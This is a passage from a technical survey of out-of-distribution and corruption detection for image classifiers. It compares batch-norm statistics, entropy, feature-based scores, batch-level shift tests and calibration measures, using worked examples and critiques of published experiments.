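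Their case against ensembles is weaker. They argue that with unlimited training data, the networks in an ensemble would agree even on images unlike the training data. They demonstrate this with a single linear layer on fixed features, where enough data determines the weights. A full network has far more freedom, and familiar images alone may never determine its output on unfamiliar ones.

The error floor is also less general than it seems, because it comes from a linear classifier, which isn't the best possible detector, using only last-layer features, which have already lost much of the information the network's task didn't require. Dong and colleagues' detector, which uses channel means from every layer, did better than energy on CIFAR-100 even when its only out-of-distribution training images were shuffled CIFAR-10 photographs, so the earlier layers evidently retain information about unfamiliar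 classes. DMS also uses channel means from many layers, but without training to weight them, it did worse than chance on unseen CIFAR-10 classes.

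## Measured results on corrupted images

Studies of detectors on corrupted images measure three different abilities. In some, the detector should flag every corrupted image, whatever the classifier predicts. In others, it should flag only the errors that corruption causes, so a noisy photograph of a cat should pass if the classifier still labels it correctly. In the rest, it should ignore corruption and flag only new classes.

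In the invented example below, a classifier labels images as cats or dogs. One detector measures the spread of activations in early channels, and the other measures predictive entropy. For both, a higher score more strongly suggests that an input is out of distribution.

| Image | Early channel statistics | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cat, classified correctly | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Clean dog, classified correctly | 0.20 | 0.10 |
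| Noisy cat, classified correctly | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Noisy dog, classified as a cat | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Clean lamp | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Clean otter | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The same scores give very different AUROCs depending on the task.

| Task | Early channel statistics | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| New classes against clean cats and dogs | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy against clean cats and dogs | 100% | 75% |
| Misclassified against correctly classified cats and dogs | 67% | 100% |
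| New classes against all cats and dogs | 50% | 75% |

Because the channel statistics detect noise perfectly, they are no better than guessing at finding new classes among noisy images. Both detectors would score perfectly on a benchmark without noisy images.

### How noise and blur change the scores

Noise affects early channels because many of their filters compare neighbouring pixels. If pixels have variance $\sigma^2$ and neighbours have correlation $\rho$, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one beside it has output variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is small in a photograph because neighbours are similar. Independent noise of variance $s^2$ in every pixel adds $2s^2$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $\rho = 0.95$ and $s = 0.1$, the output variance rises from 0.00625 to 0.02625, more than fourfold. The same noise raises the output variance of a filter that averages the two pixels by only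 8%.

Blur instead reduces the variance of the difference filter's output. The variance falls by half if the blur averages each pixel with its neighbour and pixels two places apart have a correlation of 0.90.

If the clean picture has the same spread that the BN layer stored for this filter, the standardised spread $S_c$ is 1 for the clean picture, 2.05 for the noisy one and 0.71 for the blurred one. The channel adds 1.10 to DSS for the noise but only 0.09 for the blur, so DSS should detect noise more easily. The blurred picture would even count as more familiar than the clean one under the Gaussian score $\eta_0$, because its activations are smaller.

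Noise with a mean of zero leaves the filter's average output unchanged, but the ReLU after it sets negative values to zero. If the filter's output is symmetric around zero, a wider spread therefore raises the average after the ReLU. This shifts the channel means in later layers, so DMS can respond too.

Entropy rises only if the corruption narrows the gaps between the logits. With two classes, entropy is 0.003 nats when the correct logit leads by 8, 0.040 when it leads by 5, and 0.37 when it leads by 2. If the corruption puts the wrong logit ahead by 5, entropy is again 0.040, the same as for a correct prediction with that lead. Small rises in entropy can still improve AUROC, but a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images may be too high to detect them.

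### Filtering noisy images in BOWLL

Kamath and colleagues tested their BN score as a filter for training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time. They contaminated the training stream with about 10,000 ImageNet photographs and with noisy versions of the clean images, 50,000 each for impulse noise (random pixels set to extreme values), Gaussian noise and shot noise (the graininess of pictures taken in low light). BOWLL scored batches of eight images with $\eta_1$ and discarded the unusual ones. A competing system rejected images with low softmax confidence.

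BOWLL ended with the highest accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. This is weak evidence that BN statistics detect noise better than softmax confidence, because the experiment measured the whole learning system's final accuracy instead of the filter's AUROC. BOWLL also selects informative images to label and generates synthetic images of old classes to prevent forgetting. Kamath and colleagues say the softmax system rejected some of the unwanted data but suffered from forgetting.

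The choice of data raises further doubts. The noisy images still showed CIFAR-10 classes, and keeping these images might have helped if the test images had been noisy too. The ImageNet photographs came from classes 0 to 9, which in the usual numbering include cocks, hens and ostriches, and bird is a CIFAR-10 class.

Kamath and colleagues isolated the filter's effect better in an ablation that removed one part of BOWLL at a time. They ran each version five times, using only clean CIFAR-10.

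| | With the BN filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the first new pair of classes | 78.8% ± 4.5 | 37.2% ± 0.5 |
| Final accuracy | 62.7% ± 5.6 | 58.3% ± 7.0 |
| Average change in accuracy on earlier classes | −15.1 ± 0.6 | −31.4 ± 2.2 |

The gain of 4.4 points in final accuracy is only about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. The reduction in forgetting is much clearer. This test had no noise to remove, so the filter must have been rejecting clean images that were unusual for a network trained on earlier classes, which apparently made learning less disruptive. The ablation supports filtering by familiarity during continual learning, but doesn't show how well the filter detects corruption.

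### Feature Space Singularity on ImageNet-C

A more direct comparison comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They observed that an untrained network maps all images to nearly the same point in feature space. Training moves the features of training images away from this point. Other images move too, to the extent that the network's parameters affect them in the same way as the training images. Unfamiliar images therefore tend to stay near the start. The score is the distance

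$$\text{FSSD}(x) = \lVert F(x) - F^* \rVert$$

where $F(x)$ is the feature vector of the image and $F^*$ is the average feature vector of random noise images, which stands in for the starting point. A small distance marks an image as OOD. The full method adds up weighted distances from all layers.

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet and measured how well several detectors distinguished clean images from corrupted ones, using 16 types of corruption at five severity levels. AUROC rose with severity for every detector. FSSD had the highest average AUROC at all five levels and varied least between types of corruption. The other detectors included maximum softmax probability, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and an ensemble of five networks. The comparison did not include entropy or any score based on BN running statistics.

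The comparison favours FSSD in two ways. It fits its layer weights by logistic regression on up to 1,000 images from each of the two datasets, which include examples of the shift it is meant to detect. The Mahalanobis detector also used such examples, but maximum softmax probability did not. FSSD's reference point also comes from noise, which should make noisy photographs easier to detect, although the small variation between corruptions suggests that the method isn't limited to noise.

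Two tests use face images with naturally occurring defects. In the first, the networks trained on sharp celebrity portraits and the detectors had to find blurry ones. In the second, the detectors had to distinguish web photographs of celebrities from video captures, which are generally worse in pose, lighting and resolution. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Evidence | Blurry portraits | Video captures |
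|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| ODIN | Output | 73.3% | 61.3% |
| Ensemble of five networks | Output | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| FSSD | Features | 78.3% | 86.7% |

Features work far better on the video captures, but on blur the Mahalanobis detector is no better than the ensemble. Huang and colleagues suggest that the "blurry" labels may be unreliable, or that natural blur is harder to detect than the simulated blur in ImageNet-C.

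In another experiment, Gaussian or impulse noise was added to both the familiar and the foreign test images. In one test, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the foreign ones were house numbers. In the other, the network was trained on ImageNet dogs and the foreign images were ImageNet photographs of other things. FSSD remained reliable under slight noise, while other detectors could get worse. This task is easier than finding clean foreign images among noisy familiar ones, because noise that affects both groups equally can't by itself make the familiar images look more foreign.

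### Corruptions that are easy or hard to detect

Gaussian noise is especially easy for some detectors to detect. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports that a detector built on a generative model instead of a classifier reached an AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise at all five severity levels. Evaluations that rely on added noise, such as BOWLL's, may therefore make detection look easier than it is for other shifts.

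Most post-hoc detectors barely respond to mild shifts. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* tested them on features from a vision transformer, with ImageNet as the familiar data. Most methods had an AUROC between 54% and 59% on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, and on GenImage, a set of AI-generated images. This is a poor result if the goal is to detect the shift, but a good one if the goal is to flag only new classes, because the detectors treat these images almost like the originals.

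### Bregman information on ImageNet-C

To test whether a score finds the errors that corruption causes, an experimenter can discard the most suspicious images and measure the classifier's accuracy on the rest. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2022) does this on ImageNet-C with a score called Bregman information. It is an output-based score that measures how much the logits vary between $n$ predictions for one image:

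$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{LSE}(z_i) - \mathrm{LSE}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\Big)$$

where LSE is log-sum-exp and $z_i$ is the logit vector of prediction $i$. The predictions come either from an ensemble or from one network that sees several altered copies of the image.

If two networks give a two-class image the logits (10, 0) and (0, 10), each LSE is 10.0 and the LSE of the average logits (5, 5) is 5.7, so the Bregman information $B$ is 4.3. With (20, 0) and (0, 20), $B$ is 9.3. The mutual information between prediction and network is about 0.69 nats in both cases, because each network is already almost certain. $B$ therefore retains some information about how strongly the networks disagree, which the softmax function removes. If both networks favour the same class by a wide margin, $B$ is close to zero whatever the sizes of their logits.

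Each threshold was a quantile of the scores on clean validation images, so the 0.9 quantile, for example, accepted 90% of them. A single ResNet-50 then classified the accepted images, so the ensemble improved only the filtering and not the predictions. With confidence as the score, accuracy on the accepted images fell steadily as corruption became more severe. With Bregman information and a strict threshold, accuracy depended much less on the severity and type of corruption, and the accepted corrupted images did not lower overall performance.

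The comparison measures accuracy on accepted images, which doesn't show how many correct predictions the rule rejected, so a very strict rule could look good by accepting only the easiest images. Bregman information also used several predictions per image while confidence used one, so the benefit may come from having several predictions rather than from how Bregman information combines them. A comparison with predictive entropy or mutual information from the same ensemble would have been fairer.

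### Benchmarks that count corrupted images as familiar

In *full-spectrum* OOD detection, the familiar test images include ones with covariate shift, and only new classes count as foreign. AUROC is an average over pairs, so if a share $w$ of the familiar images is shifted,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = (1 - w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{shifted}}$$

where the terms on the right compare the foreign images with clean and with shifted familiar images. The size of the drop therefore depends on how many shifted images the benchmark includes, as well as on the detector.

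Yang and colleagues built such a benchmark around CIFAR-10, with shifted images from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The table compares their near-OOD results with the standard ones from Zhang and colleagues. Both groups used a ResNet-18, with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD data, but they trained their networks separately, so the drops are approximate.

| Detector | Evidence | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC | Drop in points |
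|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output | 88.0% | 71.5% | 16.5 |
| Energy | Output | 87.6% | 65.9% | 21.7 |
| ODIN | Output | 82.9% | 61.2% | 21.7 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 84.2% | 72.5% | 11.7 |

The feature-based detector's performance drops the least here. This is consistent with features reacting strongly to corruption, because the strength of the reaction depends on the layer. Late features mostly represent what an image shows, so Mahalanobis distance can tolerate some noise when it relies on them. DMS and DSS include the early layers, which noise affects directly. The benchmark did not include either method, but the derivation above suggests that both would do badly on it.

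Yang and colleagues also tested early-layer statistics alone. For a network trained on MNIST digits, they modelled the means and standard deviations of the first layer's channels. In the standard setting, this model distinguished the digits from letters in various fonts (notMNIST) with an AUROC of 99.8%, and from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 99.9%. First-layer statistics describe little more than style, so a detector could score almost perfectly on this benchmark without recognising the digits.

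The digits benchmark also shows how strongly $w$ affects the result. House numbers and scanned postal digits are its shifted familiar images, and they make up 78% of all familiar test images. On notMNIST, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 88.8% to 32.5%. If Yang and colleagues pooled the images and used the same network, the formula gives an AUROC of only about 17% against the shifted digits alone. The network was usually more confident about letters in the familiar style than about the shifted digits.

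They proposed a score, SEM, that subtracts the style:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \ln p(x_{\text{late}}) - \ln p(x_{\text{early}})$$

SEM subtracts the log density of an image's first-layer statistics from that of its late features. A noisy photo of a cat has unlikely values for both, and the subtraction should cancel the part due to noise. A high SEM indicates a familiar image. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, SEM raised near-OOD AUROC to 75.7%, three points above Mahalanobis distance. The method also fine-tunes the network so that early statistics separate familiar images from artificially altered ones, so it isn't purely post-hoc.

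Subtracting the style term can make an image with an extremely unlikely style look familiar, because the term is then a large negative number. This probably explains why SEM accepted 99.7% of MNIST digits as CIFAR-10 images at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that scores sensitive to covariate shift can do better on such far-OOD data.

In a more practical test, Yang and colleagues trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source and counted X-rays from other hospitals as in-distribution. The near-OOD images were X-rays of hand bones and CT scans. AUROC was 21.7% for maximum softmax probability, 45.5% for energy, 80.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 97.2% for SEM. The two output scores, maximum softmax probability and energy, therefore did worse than guessing under a kind of shift that a hospital would certainly meet.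 The shifted set has only 375 images, all of COVID-positive patients, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to ImageNet. Their test set of familiar images includes ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes), and 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over 15 corruptions and five severities. They found this setting a serious challenge for all current detectors. Corruption can explain only part of the difficulty, since roughly a tenth of the familiar images come from ImageNet-C and more come from ImageNet-R.

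Training on altered images helped in both the standard and the full-spectrum settings. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training photograph, raised near-OOD AUROC in the standard setting from 76.0% to 77.5% for maximum softmax probability and from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH. However, training on photographs repainted in other styles barely changed either detector's results.

### Benchmarks that score all failures together

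A *failure-detection* benchmark measures how well a detector separates images the classifier got right from those it got wrong, regardless of where the images came from. A correctly classified noisy image of a cat should pass, while misclassified images of cats, clean or noisy, and an image of a lamp should be flagged. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, report that Jaeger and colleagues (2023) and three other groups evaluated detectors this way and all found that no newer detector did better than maximum softmax probability.

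Their own experiments, with nine detectors and 13 network architectures, suggest why. On a benchmark for new classes, a misclassified image from a familiar class counts as a false alarm if the detector flags it. A new detector can therefore improve its AUROC by giving such images less suspicious scores, without detecting any more images from new classes. When the benchmark counts all failures together, the same change makes the detector miss errors, and the advantage disappears. BN scores should also do poorly on this kind of benchmark, because in Begon and Geurts's tests DMS tended to rate misclassified images as slightly more familiar than correctly classified ones.

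To separate new classes from changes in appearance, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes that ImageNet classifiers aren't trained on. The images come from the larger collection that ImageNet was drawn from, so they look much like the training images. The newer detectors were barely better than maximum softmax probability at recognising these classes.

The researchers then divided both this dataset and ImageNet-R into 100 groups by each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a network that had never trained on ImageNet. At similar distances, the newer detectors, both output-based and feature-based, flagged familiar classes in an unusual style more readily than new classes in the usual style. In one case, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but lowered the rank of the photograph's ReAct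 score among the new-class images by 39.6%.

The detectors responded strongly to covariate shift even in networks with random, untrained weights. These networks have not learned to distinguish classes, but their filters' outputs still change when the pixels change. The variance calculation for the difference filter holds whether the filter is learned or random.

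## Detecting a shift from a batch of inputs

A smeared camera lens affects every picture the camera takes, so an operator can test many of its pictures together. A shift too small to detect in one picture may be detectable in their average.

### Averaging over n images

Suppose the standardised mean of one channel has a standard deviation of 0.5 across familiar images, and the smeared lens raises it by 0.25 in every picture. The average over $n$ independent pictures has a standard deviation of only $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, but the shift is still 0.25. If the channel means are normally distributed and the operator knows the direction of the shift, then for a shift $\delta$ and a single-image standard deviation $s$,

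$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

| Images in the batch | Standard deviation of the average | Shift in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 76% |
| 64 | 0.0625 | 4 | 99.8% |

A batch can also correct a score that ranks single images in the wrong order, as DMS did for LSUN scenes. The square of a channel's average over $n$ images has an expected value of $\delta^2 + s^2/n$, where $\delta$ is the channel's shift and $s$ is its standard deviation. Suppose foreign images have a shift of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while familiar images have no shift and a standard deviation of 0.5. For single images the expected values are 0.18 and 0.25, so the foreign images look more familiar. For batches of four they are 0.11 and 0.06,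 so the foreign images correctly score higher.

The threshold has to shrink as the batch grows. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measures the distance between a batch's average feature vector and the training average, and flags the batch if the distance exceeds

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{n}}$$

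Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features across single inputs, $\alpha$ is the accepted false-alarm rate, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.64 when $\alpha$ is 5%. The first term is the average squared distance for familiar batches, and the second allows for chance variation around it. Quadrupling the batch size halves the threshold. BN layers don't store $\Sigma$, so an operator would need familiar images to estimate it.

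Foreign images are much harder to detect when the batch also contains familiar ones. If only a fraction $f$ of the $n$ images is foreign, the average moves by $f\delta$, and the shift is about as easy to detect as in a batch of $f^2 n$ images that are all foreign. A batch of 64 with 16 foreign images is then equivalent to about four foreign images. With eight foreign images it is equivalent to about one, so the batch test does no better than testing one of the foreign images alone.

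### Channel means from four images

Dong and colleagues tested batch detection on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each batch by the average size of its Neural Mean Discrepancy, the differences between the batch's channel means and the BN running means, without training a detector. The score separated 100 four-image batches of CIFAR-10 from 100 of SVHN with an AUROC of 99.9%. They note that earlier tests that compared averages typically needed 50 images or more.

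Part of the gain comes from averaging activations before measuring their deviation. DMS, a similar score, had an AUROC of 80.3% on single house-number images with a ResNet-50. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread, averaging four of them would raise the AUROC to about 96%. Averaging the activations first improves detection more, because one image's positive deviation can cancel another's negative one, leaving mostly the deviation they share. The single-image and batch results come from different networks, so the comparison is rough. House numbers are also an easy case, and the batch experiment didn't include CIFAR-100.

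As a control, Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with an untrained ResNet-34. It couldn't separate the datasets even with batches of eight, and they conclude that the network gets its information about CIFAR-10 from training. The failure may instead come from the BN statistics. An untrained BN layer usually starts with a running mean of 0 and a running variance of 1, which don't describe any dataset, and Dong and colleagues don't mention passing CIFAR-10 through the untrained network to fill in its statistics. If they didn't, the control had no proper reference to compare with, and its failure is weak evidence about the untrained filters. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky did find that detectors on networks with random weights respond strongly to covariate shift.

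### Likelihood in training and evaluation mode

Song and colleagues used BN in a generative model, which assigns a probability density, or likelihood, to each image. A well-known flaw of such models is that, when trained on CIFAR-10, they often give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The researchers found that switching the BN layers from evaluation mode to training mode makes it possible to detect the house numbers.

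Likelihoods here are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. For RealNVP, a model built from invertible steps, CIFAR-10 test images scored 3.48 in evaluation mode and 3.51 in training mode, while images of house numbers went from 2.44 to 11.10. The CIFAR-10 score barely changed because the statistics of a familiar batch are close to the stored ones.

In a toy example, a variable $x$ takes values close to −1 and 1 equally often in training, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The model computes $x$ and a batch-normalised copy of $x$, and treats both as draws from a standard normal distribution. Foreign values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The table gives average log-likelihoods, where higher means more likely.

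| Values | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −2.84 | −2.84 |
| Foreign | −1.92 | −2.38 |

In evaluation mode, the foreign values look more likely because they lie closer to zero. Training mode stretches the normalised copy until its variance is 1, which lowers their likelihood. But they still look more likely than the familiar values, so training mode alone wouldn't correct the ranking in this example. The useful signal is the size of the change, which is 0.46 for the foreign values and 0 for the familiar ones.

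The detection score uses that change. For an image $x$, Song and colleagues build batches of 64 in which a share $r$ of the images comes from the same test set as $x$ and the rest from the training set. They write $S_r(x)$ for the average log-likelihood of $x$ in such batches, and compute

$$\Delta(x) = \lvert S_{0.1}(x) - S_{0.9}(x) \rvert$$

The final score is the rank of $\Delta(x)$ among its values for training images. When $r$ is small, the training images dominate the batch statistics, which approximates evaluation mode.

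They also tested smaller shares, using evaluation mode itself as the baseline. The table gives AUROC for RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10.

| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | Batch 90% test images | Batch 15% test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7% | 100% | 92% |
| ImageNet | 51% | 98% | 74% |
| LSUN | 70% | 99% | 77% |

PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, did less well on ImageNet, with 89% at the larger share and 62% at the smaller. Song and colleagues describe detection at 15% as reliable, but that description fits the results for house numbers better than those for photographs.

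Each image gets its own score, but that score depends heavily on the other images in the batch. At a share of 90%, about 57 of the other 63 images come from the same source as the image being scored. In the experiments, every source was either entirely in-distribution or entirely out-of-distribution. An in-distribution image placed among 57 images of house numbers would also be evaluated under unusual batch statistics, and its likelihood could change sharply too.

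### Comparing distributions of activations and outputs

Comparing averages can miss a change in the shape of a distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test can be used to detect any change, because it measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80% of familiar images have a value below 5 and only 30% of the new images do, the gap is at least 0.5. For a network with ten outputs, an operator can run one test per output and raise an alarm if any p-value is below 0.05/10. This Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

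Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of reducing images to a few numbers before testing a batch for shift. Using a classifier's softmax probabilities worked best overall on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 100 test images, this method detected the shift in 64% of cases when every image was altered, 53% when half were, and 25% when a tenth were. With 1,000 images, the rates were 84%, 72% and 54%. They suggest that detecting individual outliers may work better when only a tenth of the images are altered.

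*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) keeps the KS test but replaces the probabilities with a measure of activations inside the network. For each connection in a layer, an *activation graph* records the input activation multiplied by the connection's weight. The method averages these graphs over training images of each class, then measures how far a new image's graph lies from each average, which gives ten distances per image if there are ten classes.

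The graph can be simplified away. Since every connection from input $i$ carries the same activation $x_i$, the squared distance to class $c$ is

$$\sum_i a_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_{c,i})^2, \qquad a_i = \sum_j W_{ji}^2$$

where $\bar{x}_{c,i}$ is the class average of $x_i$, and $W_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to output $j$. MAGDiff is therefore a weighted distance from class means. It resembles DMS, but it uses training images instead of running statistics, has a separate mean for each class, and gives more weight to activations that strongly affect the next layer.

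The table gives the share of batches in which each test detected a corruption of medium strength, the fourth of six levels. The corruption affected half the images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and every image for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Corruption | Activations, 100 images | Probabilities, 100 images | Activations, 500 images | Probabilities, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise | 93.3% | 17.6% | 100% | 99.3% |
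| MNIST, blur | 63.1% | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 81.1% | 29.9% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 49.7% | 13.9% | 99.9% | 84.0% |
| Imagenette, blur | 29.3% | 4.5% | 99.1% | 13.1% |

The activations do far better here, especially on blur. With ten CIFAR-10 images, both tests detected at most 3% of the shifts reported, so the advantage appears only when the batch is large enough for either test to work. The activations also brought no improvement when only the class proportions changed, which the output probabilities already reflect well.

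The detection rate also depends on the choice of layer. On Fashion-MNIST, the average rate across all settings was 46.2% with output probabilities, 44.9% with MAGDiff on the last layer, and 53.7% with MAGDiff two layers earlier. Combining MAGDiff with the probabilities gave unimpressive results, which Arnal and colleagues attribute to the stricter Bonferroni correction that more tests require.

Some detected shifts hardly affected the classifier. On MNIST, for example, the activation test reliably detected blur that barely lowered accuracy. An operator watching for a dirty lens would want to know about the blur, but one who cares only about wrong predictions might not.

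### Averaging entropy

Averaging predictive entropy over a batch of $n$ inputs also shrinks its random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but this helps only if the shift changes the mean entropy. If half of familiar images have an entropy of 0.1 nats and half have 0.5, while every foreign image has 0.3, both groups have a mean of 0.3 and no batch size will let the mean separate them.

In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) compared the mean entropy of a batch with that of familiar ImageNet images using a t-test, a standard test for a difference in means. The shifts included noise, rotation, zoom, images altered to mislead the network, and two collections of difficult natural images. The table gives AUROC for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones with a ResNet-50. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole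 feature vectors rather than one feature at a time.

| Test | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 64% | 74% | 80% | 90% |
| KS on class probabilities | 61% | 87% | 89% | 100% |
| KS on features | 72% | 81% | 75% | 86% |
| MMD on features | 75% | 87% | 83% | 83% |

Averaging entropy helps, but less than the $\sqrt{n}$ rule implies. If all the shifts had resembled the single case in the formula, going from 10 to 1,000 images would have raised the 64% to almost 100%. Presumably some shifts leave mean entropy nearly unchanged. Comparing the distributions of the probabilities gained much more from large batches.

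Features outperformed entropy only in the smaller batches, which is hard to reconcile with MAGDiff's large lead over output probabilities. The choice of shifts may explain part of the discrepancy, since five of the 18 settings used images altered specifically to change the network's output. The testing method may also contribute, since the features went into the KS test one by one, whereas MAGDiff first condensed them into ten distances.

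The best method for small batches was Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own, which also uses entropy but looks at its distribution. It sets ten entropy thresholds, each of which accepts a known share of familiar images, and flags a batch if the accepted shares are significantly lower. Its AUROC was 78% with ten images and 95% with 50. In one batch of foreign photographs, the accepted share was normal at the 90% threshold and furthest below normal near the 40% threshold. The batch had far fewer of the most confident predictions than familiar images do, but not many more very uncertain ones.

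This method stores only ten thresholds and their bounds, so a test took 0.0005 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the KS test on probabilities with a simulated reference set of a million images. However, it responds only to drops in confidence, so it would miss a shift that made the network more confident.

None of these experiments compares mean entropy with deviations from BN running means on the same network and batches, so the 99.9% that Dong and colleagues report can't show that BN statistics gain more from batching than entropy does.

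### Finding the inputs responsible

An alarm from a batch test means that the batch as a whole looks unusual, but it doesn't identify which images are out-of-distribution. Rabanser and colleagues state that their tests can't decide this for any given image. They looked for images whose removal would make the batch look much more normal, but the results were unremarkable. A classifier trained to tell the new images from the familiar ones was more useful for picking out typical examples of the shift, but it was poor at detecting shifts with 100 images or fewer.

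A batch can also be unusual when every image in it is in-distribution. If a channel's standardised mean is about −1 for frogs and +1 for trucks, and its standard deviation over both classes is 1, the mean of a batch of 64 trucks lies about eight standard errors from the expected average. This happens because the images aren't independent draws from the training mixture. Consecutive video frames cause the same problem.

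Large batches also reveal harmless differences. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. By their own check, the difference was harmless to the classifier.

### Patches of one image as a batch

When every input in a batch is a patch of the same image, there is no need to work out which input is foreign. *DisCoPatch* describes a detector that uses such batches. Its core is a *discriminator*, a network trained to tell real image patches from artificial ones. The artificial patches come from a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses and reconstructs images and can also generate new ones from random noise. Its reconstructions tend to lack fine detail, while generated patches can have too much, so the discriminator learns to reject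 patches with either fault.

At test time the detector cuts 64 random patches of 64 × 64 pixels from one 256 × 256 image. The BN layers normalise these patches using the patches' own mean and variance instead of running statistics, and the image's score is the average over its patches. For ImageNet, the detector's AUROC was 95.1% on near-OOD images, 96.6% on far-OOD images and 97.2% on ImageNet-C (95.5% in the abstract). The best of the other detectors tested reached 89.7%, 97.8% and 91.9%. The discriminator took 1.56 milliseconds per image, compared with 9 to 31 for the others.

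Replacing BN with instance normalisation, which standardises each patch by itself, lowered AUROC from 97.2% to 86.2% on ImageNet-C, but only from 95.1% to 92.8% on near-OOD images. Statistics shared between patches therefore matter most for detecting corruption.

Patches gain less from averaging than separate images do. If a channel's mean has variance $s_b^2$ between images and $s_w^2$ between patches of one image, the average over $N$ independently drawn patches has variance

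$$s_b^2 + \frac{s_w^2}{N}$$

More patches reduce only the second term. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 90.3% with four patches to 95.1% with 64, but only to 95.3% with 512.

A related experiment used whole images, with each batch either entirely in-distribution or entirely OOD. Near-OOD AUROC was 64.9% for one image, 90.2% for batches of 16 and 99.3% for batches of 64. The $\sqrt{n}$ rule would predict 94% and 99.9% for these two batch sizes from the single-image AUROC, so the improvement is close to what averaging alone would give. The gain on far-OOD data was smaller, from 70.9% for one image to 96.1% for batches of 64.

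The near-OOD result for patches is surprising, because the discriminator trains without class labels and receives only small pieces of each image. One possible reason is that the images were processed differently. *DisCoPatch* lists an ImageNet source already resized to 256 × 256 pixels, while the foreign datasets came from OpenOOD and needed resizing. ImageNet-C comes at 224 × 224, so enlarging it would slightly blur even the most mildly corrupted images. A detector this sensitive to fine detail could respond to traces of resizing. Putting clean ImageNet photographs through the same steps as each foreign dataset would show how much of the result depends on the processing.

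## Calibration under shift, and what updating the batch-norm statistics does

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration makes a confidence or entropy threshold interpretable, but a calibrated classifier doesn't necessarily detect out-of-distribution inputs well, and both calibration and detection can get worse when the images change.

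### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

For 100 invented predictions, the calculation looks like this.

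| Predictions in the bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.08. An operator could bring it to zero by relabelling the three confidence levels as 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. This rescaling is strictly increasing, so it would not change the order of the predictions or the AUROC of a detector that flags low confidence. Conversely, a network that gave every image a confidence of 0.77, the overall accuracy here, would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 50%.

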